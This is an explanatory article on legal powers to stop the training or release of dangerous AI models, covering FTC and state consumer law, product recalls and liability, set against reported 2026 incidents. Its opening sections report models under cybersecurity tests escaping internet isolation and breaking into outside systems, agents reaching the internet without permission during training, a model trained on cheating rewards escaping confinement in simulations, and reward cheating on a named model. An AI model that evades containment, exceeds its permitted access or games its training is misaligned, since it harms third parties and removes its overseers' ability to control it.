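# Legal powers to stop the training or release of dangerous AI models

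## What does it take to stop a dangerous AI model by law?

A legal power to stop an AI model lets a government, regulator or court prevent a developer from training, using or releasing the model, or make the developer stop after it has begun. Most of these powers come from older laws, such as those on consumer protection, product safety, privacy and export control, while others come from a few newer statutes on AI itself. Each power applies only to certain models, at certain stages and on certain grounds.

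Generative AI models produce text, code or images, and can also act on other computers as "agents" when a developer connects them to software tools. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Statutes define frontier models by the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue or tested capability. Training produces the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learns. Anyone who has a copy of the weights file and enough computing power can run the model, so controlling the model requires controlling the copies.

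Developers learn what a model can do through evaluations, which are tests of its capabilities and behaviour. In a typical cybersecurity evaluation, the model must break into a mock computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. To measure the underlying model, developers often run these tests without the safeguards they add for customers, and they rely on isolation from the internet to prevent harm.

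### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

That isolation failed more than once in 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, models under test got around the controls that cut them off from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a model had entered an outside organisation's real systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic and its testing partner had mistakenly left internet access open while telling the models that they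 had none. Anthropic at first judged this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to behave as its developer intends. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment failures, motivated reasoning and recklessness.

Both companies then voluntarily stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and was the second leading laboratory to disclose such a step, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. When OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August, a White House official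 said that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused again in September after another research model reached the internet, and resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in an earlier review and had not verified the repairs.

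No standing promise obliged Anthropic to pause either. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, had since 2023 included a pledge to halt development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the pledge. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company reasoned that a developer who stops alone falls behind less careful rivals and loses its influence on safety. They accept much of that argument, and note that the old pledge was weaker than it looked because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. The company therefore decides both when to stop and when to start again. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky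 Systems* reported a bipartisan bill that would instead let the US Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. The bill was introduced in July and gave the Hugging Face incident as its reason.

### Five stages of a model's life

How much such an order could achieve depends on the stage the model has reached. The first stage, **training**, carries risks of its own because reinforcement learning lets the model write and run code. OpenAI found that during training runs in May and June its agents had exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission. Training can also teach a model to behave badly. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating, and in simulations the model then escaped its confinement and attacked third-party systems. But developers can undo the most at this stage, because they save copies of the weights during training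 and can return to an earlier one. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after signs of cheating. Halting training wastes some of the developer's time and computing power but takes nothing away from customers.

**Internal deployment** begins when the company uses the model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments. Outsiders may not know that the model exists, but it can still attack systems beyond the company, as the Hugging Face incident showed, and thieves can steal its weights. Williams and Freund also describe how a model with wide access inside a company could manipulate the training of its successors, a risk that Anthropic now tracks. After the July intrusion, OpenAI (2026) deactivated the research model responsible, encrypted it and ended its researchers' access. The company could withdraw the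 model completely without being able to undo the intrusion.

In a **limited release**, the developer gives access to chosen outsiders, such as testers or vetted customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced this arrangement for that model's most advanced cybersecurity functions. The developer still holds the weights, knows who the users are and can cut them off individually. Some of the added danger comes from the outsiders' computers. The three breaches that Anthropic disclosed all began in or around a testing partner's environment.

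**General release** opens the model to anyone who signs up, and among millions of users some will want help with an attack. The developer can still end the service, and the US government relied on this when it used export law to shut down Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Ending the service does not retrieve anything the model has already produced, such as working attack code, and it cuts off every lawful user who has built something on the model. A mistaken order does the most commercial damage at this stage.

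Anyone who downloads a model's **published weights** can run the model on their own machine and train away its safeguards. An authority can order a website to stop hosting the file and can pursue particular users, but it has no way to collect the copies. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI told the government of California in October 2026 that a developer cannot always disable independent copies on outside infrastructure. A legal power that begins after publication can therefore only slow the spread of an open-weight model.

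In the same letter OpenAI argued that no universal off switch exists. Depending on the case, someone may have to halt a training run, isolate an agent, cut off its tools or network access, or suspend a service. OpenAI wanted the duty to fall on whoever controls the operation, which may be the developer, a supplier of computing power or a business that uses the model. A legal order addressed only to the developer may therefore not reach the party able to stop the operation.

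### Kinds of power

Authorities hold powers of very different strength, and the strongest are the rarest. The table arranges them in rising order of force.

| Power | What the authority can require | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Reports, documents, notice of incidents | None |
| Demand access for tests | Examination of the model by officials or outside evaluators | None, though the authority no longer depends on the developer's account |
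| Impose conditions | Safeguards, monitoring, limits on who may use the model | It continues in restricted form |
| Fine | Payment for a breach | None directly; a rich developer can pay and carry on |
| Suspend | A halt for a set time or until the developer meets a condition | It stops, and may restart |
| Prohibit | No training, use or release | It stops for good, or never begins |
| Recall | Withdrawal of a model already supplied | It stops wherever the developer still controls the copies |

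Only suspension, prohibition and recall are stop orders in the strict sense, meaning binding orders to halt a model's training, use or release. A condition can amount to a stop order in practice if the developer cannot meet it. The weaker powers matter because a stop order must be based on facts, and the developer holds most of them. Sometimes even the developer lacks them. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office to Anthropic, the company's earliest incident went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. A duty to report incidents would have produced no report in those months, because the company did not know of anything to report. A condition requiring live monitoring of tests might have led to earlier detection.

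The powers also differ in when they apply. Prior approval, usually through licensing, makes an activity unlawful until an authority permits it. Damages and most fines come after an injury or a breach, and they protect the public mainly by making later developers more careful. That works tolerably where a company can pay for the harm it causes, but badly for a catastrophe or for weights that thousands of people have already copied, because no payment reverses either. The drawback of acting early is that the authority must rely on a prediction.

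Some orders fall between these two, since they respond to a threat before the injury has happened. A court can grant an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it, and a preliminary injunction applies while the judge is still deciding the case. A regulator can issue its own order if a statute gives it that power. Two proposals put to California in autumn 2026 differ on who should order a halt. Anthropic suggested that the state's attorney general should be able to ask a court for a temporary halt once an independent assessment had confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. The state administration's own report, which UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* summarises, would let officials order the halt themselves, with immediate effect, and leave the developer to challenge it in court afterwards. Anthropic's version keeps the model running while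 the judge considers the matter, so it may fail to prevent harm if the danger is real and moves fast. The state's version keeps the model off during the challenge, which harms the company and its customers if the officials are wrong, until a court corrects the error. Neither proposal is law, and California has no such emergency power today.

### Four questions to ask of any power

Each of these powers can be described by who decides, what they must find, at what stage of the model's life they can act, and who reviews the decision. In November 2026, four nonprofit organisations asked a court to freeze frontier development at five companies (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). According to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*, they want the San Francisco Superior Court to suspend both the training and the deployment of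 next-generation models until the companies prove that the technology is under human control. In this case a judge decides, and higher courts review the decision. The requested order would apply from training onwards, which is earlier than most regulators can act. To grant it, the judge must find a breach of California's unfair competition law. The danger of the models is relevant because the plaintiffs say that creating it is an unlawful business practice, and the case could fail on that point however dangerous the models are.

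Even where a law addresses danger directly, the hardest part is often establishing that a model is dangerous. Anthropic (2026) gave this as one reason for rewriting its scaling policy, saying that the science of evaluation could not settle whether a model had crossed a given threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not establish that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had appeared before they ended. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic also conceded that its checks before release had given no warning of such severe misalignment. Anthropic has an interest in how these thresholds are set, but its admission that its own tests fell short deserves some weight because it reflects poorly on the company. If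 a statute requires proof of danger, officials will seldom have it in time.

If the law requires only suspicion, officials can shut down a harmless product or punish a company they dislike, so review matters a great deal. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the US government's power to sanction AI companies already has few clear limits and that this endangers constitutionally protected expression. The objection applies mainly to the terms of a stop power: whether it has a stated standard of evidence, a time limit, and a court able to lift the order quickly.

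Someone must also be able to carry the order out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could both quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to a system that has escaped its operator's control. Officials would first have to find the hardware. It might then keep running on backup power, as data centres did in two recent events when their grid connection failed. If the companies involved will not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic route to a shutdown.

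## What can consumer protection law stop, and what does it miss?

Several of the 2026 attempts to halt frontier development through the courts rest on consumer protection law. The nonprofits suing in San Francisco rely on a California consumer protection statute, Florida and Arkansas are using their own, and a federal agency is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic under the national one. Legislators wrote these laws mainly to stop false advertising and unfair business practices, but the terms are broad enough to cover AI developers, and they sometimes let a court intervene before anyone has been harmed. However, the authority has to prove that the developer wronged consumers, and a model can be extremely dangerous even if its developer has not done so.

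### The Federal Trade Commission's powers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law across most of the US economy. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids companies to deceive consumers or treat them unfairly, and it is not specific to any industry or technology. Deception and unfairness have separate tests, and a practice that meets either one is unlawful.

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A company's claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are behaving reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove bad intent, or that anyone lost money. A developer that falsely told customers that outside experts had tested its model would probably break the law as soon as it published the claim.

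Unfairness is harder to prove. Congress set the test in 1994, in 15 U.S.C. 45(n). The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. Consumers must have no reasonable way to avoid the injury themselves, and the benefits of the practice to consumers or to competition must not outweigh it. The FTC may treat established public policy as evidence but not as its main ground, so it could not declare a model unfair mainly because public policy favors caution with AI.

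A case usually begins with a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena for documents, written answers or testimony. If the company refuses, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Once the commissioners have reason to believe the company has broken the law, they can vote to issue a complaint. Most companies settle at this point and accept a consent order. If the company fights, an administrative judge inside the agency hears the evidence, and the commissioners decide any appeal. They can issue a cease-and-desist order, which a federal court of appeals may review. The process can take years. A first breach of Section 5 normally carries no fine. Civil penalties, now more than $50,000 per violation, generally apply only when a company disobeys an order or breaks a specific rule.

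Section 13(b) is the closest thing the FTC has to an emergency stop order. The agency can go straight to a federal district court when it has reason to believe a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. The judge considers the FTC's chance of winning and weighs the interests on each side, and can grant a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction without requiring the agency to post a bond. If the FTC has not yet issued its own complaint, it must do so within a period the court sets, at most 20 days, or the injunction lapses. In what the statute calls "proper cases", the court can make the injunction permanent.

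The present tense in "is violating" can block cases over past conduct. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), a federal appeals court threw out a case because the company had ended the disputed conduct years earlier and the FTC had not shown that the company was about to resume it. A developer that has already switched off a dangerous model could make the same argument, as OpenAI might about the research model it deactivated in July. The FTC would then have to show that the developer was about to repeat the practice with another model.

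Until 2021 the FTC also used Section 13(b) to recover money. The Supreme Court ended this in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, which involved a payday lender that a lower court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion. The Court held unanimously that the section authorises injunctions but not monetary relief. The FTC can still seek money through Section 19 of the Act, but only if a company has broken a specific rule or, after a full administrative case, if its conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The FTC therefore keeps its power to stop a model, but the deterrent is weaker because a developer that breaks Section 5 for the first time will often keep what it has earned.

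State attorneys general have similar powers. Every state has its own statute against unfair or deceptive practices, many of them modelled on Section 5, and a state can sue without waiting for the federal government. Some of these statutes are stronger than the federal one. Arkansas can seek penalties from the first violation, and Florida's attorney general can ask for an injunction against anyone "likely to violate" the state's act. But Florida's legislature told its courts to give great weight to how the FTC and federal courts interpret Section 5, so a narrow federal reading can weaken a Florida case.

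### Orders to destroy a model

The most drastic remedy the FTC has obtained against AI systems is the model deletion order, also called algorithmic disgorgement, which makes a company destroy models built with unlawfully obtained data. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, agreed to one in 2021. According to the FTC, the company told users that it would apply face recognition only if they switched it on, but it was on by default for most users. The company also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. Everalbum had to delete those photos, the numerical face profiles it had made without consent, and every face recognition model it had developed with users' pictures.

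WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled in 2022 over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The government alleged that the company had violated the federal law on children's online privacy by collecting children's data without properly telling parents or getting their consent. WW paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the data and any models or algorithms derived from it.

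In both cases the company committed an offence in how it got or used the data, and it had to delete the model because the model was a product of that offence. There is no such basis for ordering a developer to delete a frontier model trained on lawful data, however dangerous the model is.

The Rite Aid case comes closer to a ban on a harmful system. From 2012 to 2020 the pharmacy chain used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. The FTC alleged that this was unfair, in part because Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. In a December 2023 settlement, the company accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance and had to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them.

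The Rite Aid case therefore supports an argument that careless deployment of an AI system can itself be unlawful. But the FTC had evidence of eight years of false accusations, which is much stronger than a forecast of harm. All three companies settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC can impose deletion on a company that resists. No frontier developer has yet had to destroy a model that its business depends on.

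### From the GPT-4 complaint to the Rytr reversal

On 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a Washington advocacy group, sent the FTC an early request to halt a frontier model. CAIDP's *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023) asked the agency to investigate, "enjoin further commercial releases of GPT-4" and make sure that the company put guardrails in place. *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint* (Meyer, 2023) reported that, at the same time, civil society groups in Europe called on their own regulators to act.

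CAIDP described GPT-4 as biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety, and objected that OpenAI had released it without an independent assessment. It quoted OpenAI's warning that AI systems could entrench ideologies and falsehoods. It also quoted earlier FTC guidance that AI should be "transparent, explainable, fair, and empirically sound", and argued that GPT-4 was none of these. These arguments were legally weak. Such guidance is not binding, and a system can be opaque without meeting the statutory test for unfairness. OpenAI's published warnings about the risks also made deception harder to prove.

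In July 2023 the Washington Post reported that the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI. The FTC asked about data security and false statements that ChatGPT had made about real people. It is unclear how far CAIDP's complaint prompted the investigation. CAIDP filed supplements in July and November and later had to ask the agency about the complaint's status. The FTC did not seek an injunction, and OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024.

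The FTC then took a narrower view of its powers. In September 2024 it had brought a case against Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing service. One feature wrote detailed product reviews from very little input, and some users had generated hundreds or thousands of them. Rytr settled, and a December 2024 order banned it from offering any review-generating service. On 22 December 2025, the FTC set the order aside. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, this was the agency's first step under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which had directed it to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation.

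The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives legal reasons as well as that political one. The original case relied on the "means and instrumentalities" doctrine, under which a supplier is liable for giving others the means to deceive the public. The commissioners accepted that the doctrine applies when a supplier provides deceptive marketing material, when the product is inherently deceptive, or when the supplier knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product unlawfully. They found none of this in the complaint, which did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, had dissented from the original case, arguing that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils, printers and smartphones.

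The unfairness claim failed for a similar reason. The complaint contained no facts showing that injury to consumers was likely, and the tool had legitimate uses. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concludes that the agency will now require evidence of consumer harm before it invokes unfairness. That would make it harder to stop a model because of what it could do, since nearly every dangerous capability also has a lawful use. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help defenders as well as criminals.

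A later commission could take a different view from *Rytr*, though. The company consented to the reversal, so nobody argued the other side. The criticism was also about missing facts, and a complaint that included records of a model breaking into a real company would answer much of it.

### The 2026 inquiry and the state lawsuits

Such records now exist, and the FTC is collecting them. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency opened an inquiry in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, which OpenAI and Anthropic had used to examine incidents.

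On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands covered documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The documents on incidents and safeguards would bear mainly on the legal test for unfairness, and the marketing materials would bear on the test for deception by showing what the companies had led customers to believe.

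On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An agency spokesperson told Curi that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors that day, warned them that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. By 4 November the FTC had not announced formal action against either company or a date for the testimony (Infobae, *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*, 2026).

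Ferguson told Reuters in September, according to Infobae, that companies should answer for the harm their chatbots do, and that the logs showed systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. If he is right about the logs, a Section 5 case is easier to make, because the law applies to a company's practices and giving an instruction is something the company did. But Anthropic has blamed some of the behaviour on its models' recklessness, so the evidence is less clear than he suggests.

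The states moved faster and asked for more. On 3 August the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the Hugging Face attack. They told the company to stop all tests of the kind that led to the attack until it could show that it could run them "in a controlled and responsible way", in the words of the Iowa Attorney General (2026). The letter was not binding, but the Alabama Attorney General, who had signed it, opened an investigation under his state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and called the incident an "AI lab leak".

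Florida had sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, before the attack. The Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and addicted minors, and that OpenAI misrepresented its safety. On 28 September the state asked for a temporary injunction that, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) lists the motion as still under consideration.

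Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their complaints mostly concern dangerous advice and emotional manipulation, especially of teenagers, but also cite the summer's cyberattacks. The states link the two by alleging that OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Idaho's complaint mentions "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause on advanced model testing, according to Stan's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026). It also wants limits on the development of self-improving models until OpenAI adds safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT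 Safety Concerns*.

These suits could well change how ChatGPT treats children, but they are much less likely to halt frontier development, because courts generally fit an injunction to the violation they have found. If a judge finds that OpenAI misled parents, the obvious orders are warnings, age checks and an end to the misleading claims. To win a ban on training the next model, a state would have to separately link that training to harm to its consumers. Florida faces a further difficulty because its act does not apply to claims for personal injury or death, which belong to product liability and private suits. The state can reply that it is suing over deception and that the deaths show why the deception mattered.

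### One dangerous model under both tests

The difficulties are clearer in a case without children or advertising. Suppose a developer finishes training a model that could help an ordinary criminal shut down a hospital's computers. The developer uses the model only to write its own software. It doesn't sell access to the model, hasn't announced it and has never called it safe. The developer's protection of the model against theft is mediocre, and an employee reports all this to the FTC.

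A deception case would probably fail because the company has made no claim about the model, and the model has no customers to mislead. Silence counts as deception only when it leaves people with a false impression, for instance about something they are buying. The FTC's best chance would be to examine the company's promises elsewhere. If its website assures customers of an older chatbot that it tests every model before internal use, or that it guards model weights to a certain standard, those assurances may be false. The agency would have to show that they mattered to customers. Even then, the company could often comply by withdrawing the promise, and could keep running the model.

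The FTC's power over unfair practices offers more. It requires a harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, which is easy to show because hospital patients cannot avoid an attack by a model they have never heard of. The company would argue that the model's benefits outweigh the harm because it makes engineers more productive and helps them repair security flaws. The FTC could answer that the company would keep most of these benefits if it ran the model on isolated machines. This suggests that the FTC should challenge the weak security, which has almost no benefits to weigh against the risk, rather than the model's existence.

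The remaining problem is whether injury is "likely". Outsiders cannot use the model unless someone steals it, an insider leaks it or it gets out by itself. If, for illustration, the chance of this in a year were 2 per cent and the resulting attacks would cost the public $5 billion, the expected loss would be $100 million. That would be more than enough to justify better security, but most people would not call a 2 per cent chance likely.

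In a 2016 decision against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed patient records, the FTC reasoned that a practice may be unfair when the possible injury is very large, even if its probability is low. The federal appeals court in Atlanta doubted this when it suspended the order later that year, and did not read "likely" in the statute to include something with a low likelihood. In 2018 the same court struck the order down on another ground, so it never settled the question. Whether the FTC can act against catastrophic risks from AI, which are often severe but improbable, depends largely on which reading is right.

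The FTC's case could succeed if intruders were already inside the developer's network, or if earlier models had repeatedly broken out of the same test environment, because it could then describe injury as likely in the ordinary sense. It would also have to ask for a specific order. The court struck down the LabMD order because it required a "reasonable" security programme without identifying what the company had to do or stop doing. An order to make the model safe would have the same defect. An order not to run the model on any machine connected to the internet would be specific, and it would in effect halt the work if the developer could not do it offline.

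### What the law misses

Consumer protection law covers injury to consumers, and many victims of a dangerous model would be hard to describe as consumers. Courts do not require the victim to be a customer of the company. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), an appeals court upheld a case against a website that let users create cheques without verifying that they controlled the bank account, although many of the victims were strangers whose accounts fraudsters had drawn on. The FTC has also treated small businesses as consumers. But a break-in at a government agency, damage to national security or a model that undermines its developer's control would be hard to bring under the statute until ordinary people were harmed.

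Consumer protection law is also hard to use before harm has happened. The FTC can act early against practices "likely" to cause harm, but judges have been wary of relying on that word. In 2017 a federal judge dismissed the agency's unfairness claim against D-Link, a maker of routers and internet cameras with serious security flaws, because the FTC had not identified anyone whose data had been taken or misused. A developer whose dangerous model had caused no known harm would rely on that decision.

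Section 5 also does not require developers to test a model or to tell anyone the results. Failing to test can count against a company afterwards, as it did for Rite Aid, but a company that has not looked for a danger has less to disclose. The FTC can order companies to file special reports, as it did in September 2025 with several makers of companion chatbots, but it has to know what to ask. Infobae reports, citing Ars Technica, that OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to give notice of some of the 2026 incidents. The federal demand for immediate notice came in October from the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs.

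This means consumer protection law can do almost nothing about internal deployment. As the worked example suggests, there is little basis for a deception claim when a model has no buyers, and the regulator may not know the model exists. The law becomes easier to use as the model nears public release, because the developer has to advertise it and people begin to rely on it. By then, a halt costs more and may come too late.

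Proving a case takes time even when the harm is public. The FTC sent its first document demands about three months after the Hugging Face attack, long after researchers at OpenAI had shut the model down. A full case can take much longer. Dozens of states sued Meta over teenage users in October 2023, and Fortune reports that the company agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger safety measures in August 2026. The settlement was a major success for state consumer law, but a frontier developer can train several generations of models in the nearly three years it took.

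The deception test also gives developers a reason to promise little about safety, since they then have fewer promises to break. If Anthropic had kept its old pledge to pause and then ignored it, a state could have called the pledge deceptive. Now that the company has dropped the pledge, a state can make that argument only about conduct before the change or about promises that remain. Laws against false safety statements work best when other laws require developers to publish accurate safety information.

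### How far the existing words could stretch

Defenders of the present law can answer much of this by pointing out that the FTC does not have to wait for a disaster. Congress wrote the unfairness test to cover conduct "likely to cause" harm, and Section 13(b) to cover companies "about to violate" the law. When hackers stole the card details of more than 600,000 hotel guests from Wyndham, the company argued that criminals had done the harm. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected this as a complete defence and added that conduct can be unfair before any injury occurs. A developer that guards a powerful model poorly is in much the same position as Wyndham, and after the events of 2026 it can hardly claim that an escape or intrusion was unforeseeable.

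Rules against false safety claims reach further than the example of the silent developer suggests, because real frontier developers usually publish testing reports, security commitments and safety policies, partly to win customers. A material falsehood in any of these could support a case without proof that the model is dangerous. This helps while the science of evaluation is unsettled, since it is usually easier to show that a company skipped a test than to show what the test would have found.

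The reply is strongest against weak security and broken promises, where a court could quickly issue a narrow order if the FTC had good evidence. It is weaker against a careful developer whose model is dangerous anyway. It also depends on the FTC's willingness to act. Under Ferguson, the FTC has abandoned the Rytr order but also opened the widest inquiry yet into frontier developers, and no law requires it to finish that inquiry. Curi says he agrees that companies should not release unsafe AI systems, but the FTC Act does not state this as a rule.

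Stretching the law further carries its own risk. According to Londono, writing for the Cato Institute, the FTC also intends to pursue AI companies if it considers ideological bias in their models deceptive. If bias counts as deception, almost any disappointing feature of a model might too. Companies have some protection because the FTC has to prove its case to a judge if they resist, but many settle to avoid the expense, as Rytr did.

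### Consumer law in Britain and Australia

British and Australian consumer law share most of these limits. Since April 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law, order it to stop and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which makes it quicker and more forceful than the FTC on a first offence. In most cases, however, a practice breaks British consumer law only if it is likely to change the average consumer's decision about a purchase, and consumers make no such decision about a model that its developer keeps in-house. Australian courts can grant an injunction against conduct that a company is only proposing, even without an imminent danger of substantial damage, but the conduct must still breach the Australian Consumer Law, for instance by misleading people. The Australian Treasury reviewed whether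 that law suits AI and reported in October 2025 that it broadly does, recommending clarifications rather than a new scheme. The review concerned people who buy AI products and services, and its conclusion is reasonable for them, but it did not set out to decide whether anyone should be able to stop a model before it goes on sale.

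## Can product safety rules or lawsuits take a model off the market?

Product safety authorities can order a dangerous heater out of the shops even if the company advertised it honestly. This power seems better suited to dangerous AI models than rules against misleading claims, but legislators wrote it for physical goods, and it is doubtful whether it covers a model that people use over the internet. Courts have more freedom. They can award damages once a model has hurt someone, and in principle they can order a developer to stop, as several plaintiffs asked them to do in 2026.

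### Recall powers

The US Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 covers "any article, or component part thereof" that a company makes or distributes for sale to consumers or for their personal use, except cars, medicines and some other goods that have their own regulators. "Article" ordinarily means a physical thing, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which enforces the Act, has dealt with software mainly as part of physical products.

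In November 2025 a consumer group found that Kumma, a teddy bear running on an OpenAI model, would tell children where to find matches and knives. The toymaker suspended sales and OpenAI cut off the toymaker's access, both voluntarily. The commission could have treated the bear as defective, but to give OpenAI an order it would have had to argue that a model on a distant server was a component part of the toy. That argument is weaker still for a chatbot sold on its own, and no court has settled it.

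A company must tell the commission within 24 hours of learning that a product may have a seriously hazardous defect. They then usually negotiate a voluntary recall. If the company refuses, the commission must hold a formal hearing before it can order the company to stop distribution, warn the public and offer a repair, replacement or refund. This can take years. The commission began a case against Amazon over faulty carbon monoxide detectors and other goods in July 2021 and issued its final order in January 2025. In an emergency, the commission can ask a federal court to stop sales immediately, but this power probably doesn't cover a hosted model.

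The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, is more ambiguous. It covers "any item" that consumers are likely to use, paid or free, including an item supplied as part of a service. Anyone assessing a product's safety must consider its cybersecurity and its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". The drafters plainly had AI in mind, but they did not say whether software alone is an item. The EU's newer liability directive expressly names software. This may show that EU law now regards software as a product, but it may also show that legislators mention software when they want to include it, which would suggest that the safety regulation leaves it out. Even if software counts, a company that hosts a model could argue that it provides a service and not an item.

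If the regulation does apply, national authorities can ban sales and order a recall, and approved consumer associations can ask a court to stop breaches. But the regulation defines a recall as a measure to achieve "the return of a product", and users of a hosted chatbot have nothing to return, though the developer can end the service. People who have downloaded a model's weights can keep a copy even if they return the file.

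Both laws also begin to apply when a product is supplied to consumers. Neither lets an authority stop a company from training a model or using it internally.

### Damages

A person already injured by a model can sue for compensation. In a negligence case, the claimant must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused their injury. Under strict product liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, but must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Many American courts also expect evidence that a safer design was feasible. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital, an injured patient would have to show that the attack would have failed without the model's help, and that the developer should be held liable for the criminal's deliberate act.

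A developer that loses a lawsuit for damages can pay and keep running the model. The threat of damages is also weakest as a deterrent for the largest risks, because a developer can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and its developer has $50 billion. The expected loss is $5 billion for the public but only $500 million for the developer, which therefore has little financial reason to spend more than $500 million on prevention.

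The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes claims easier to win. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, whether users install it or access it through the cloud. A substantial update after that date can bring an older model under the new rules. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Both powers matter for AI because outsiders can seldom explain why a model behaved as it did.

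However, only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they do not use solely for work, or loss of data they do not use for work at all. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used the directive after the July attack. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity, which would cover some open-weight models. It provides only for compensation, so a successful claimant cannot use it to have the model withdrawn.

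### The chatbot cases

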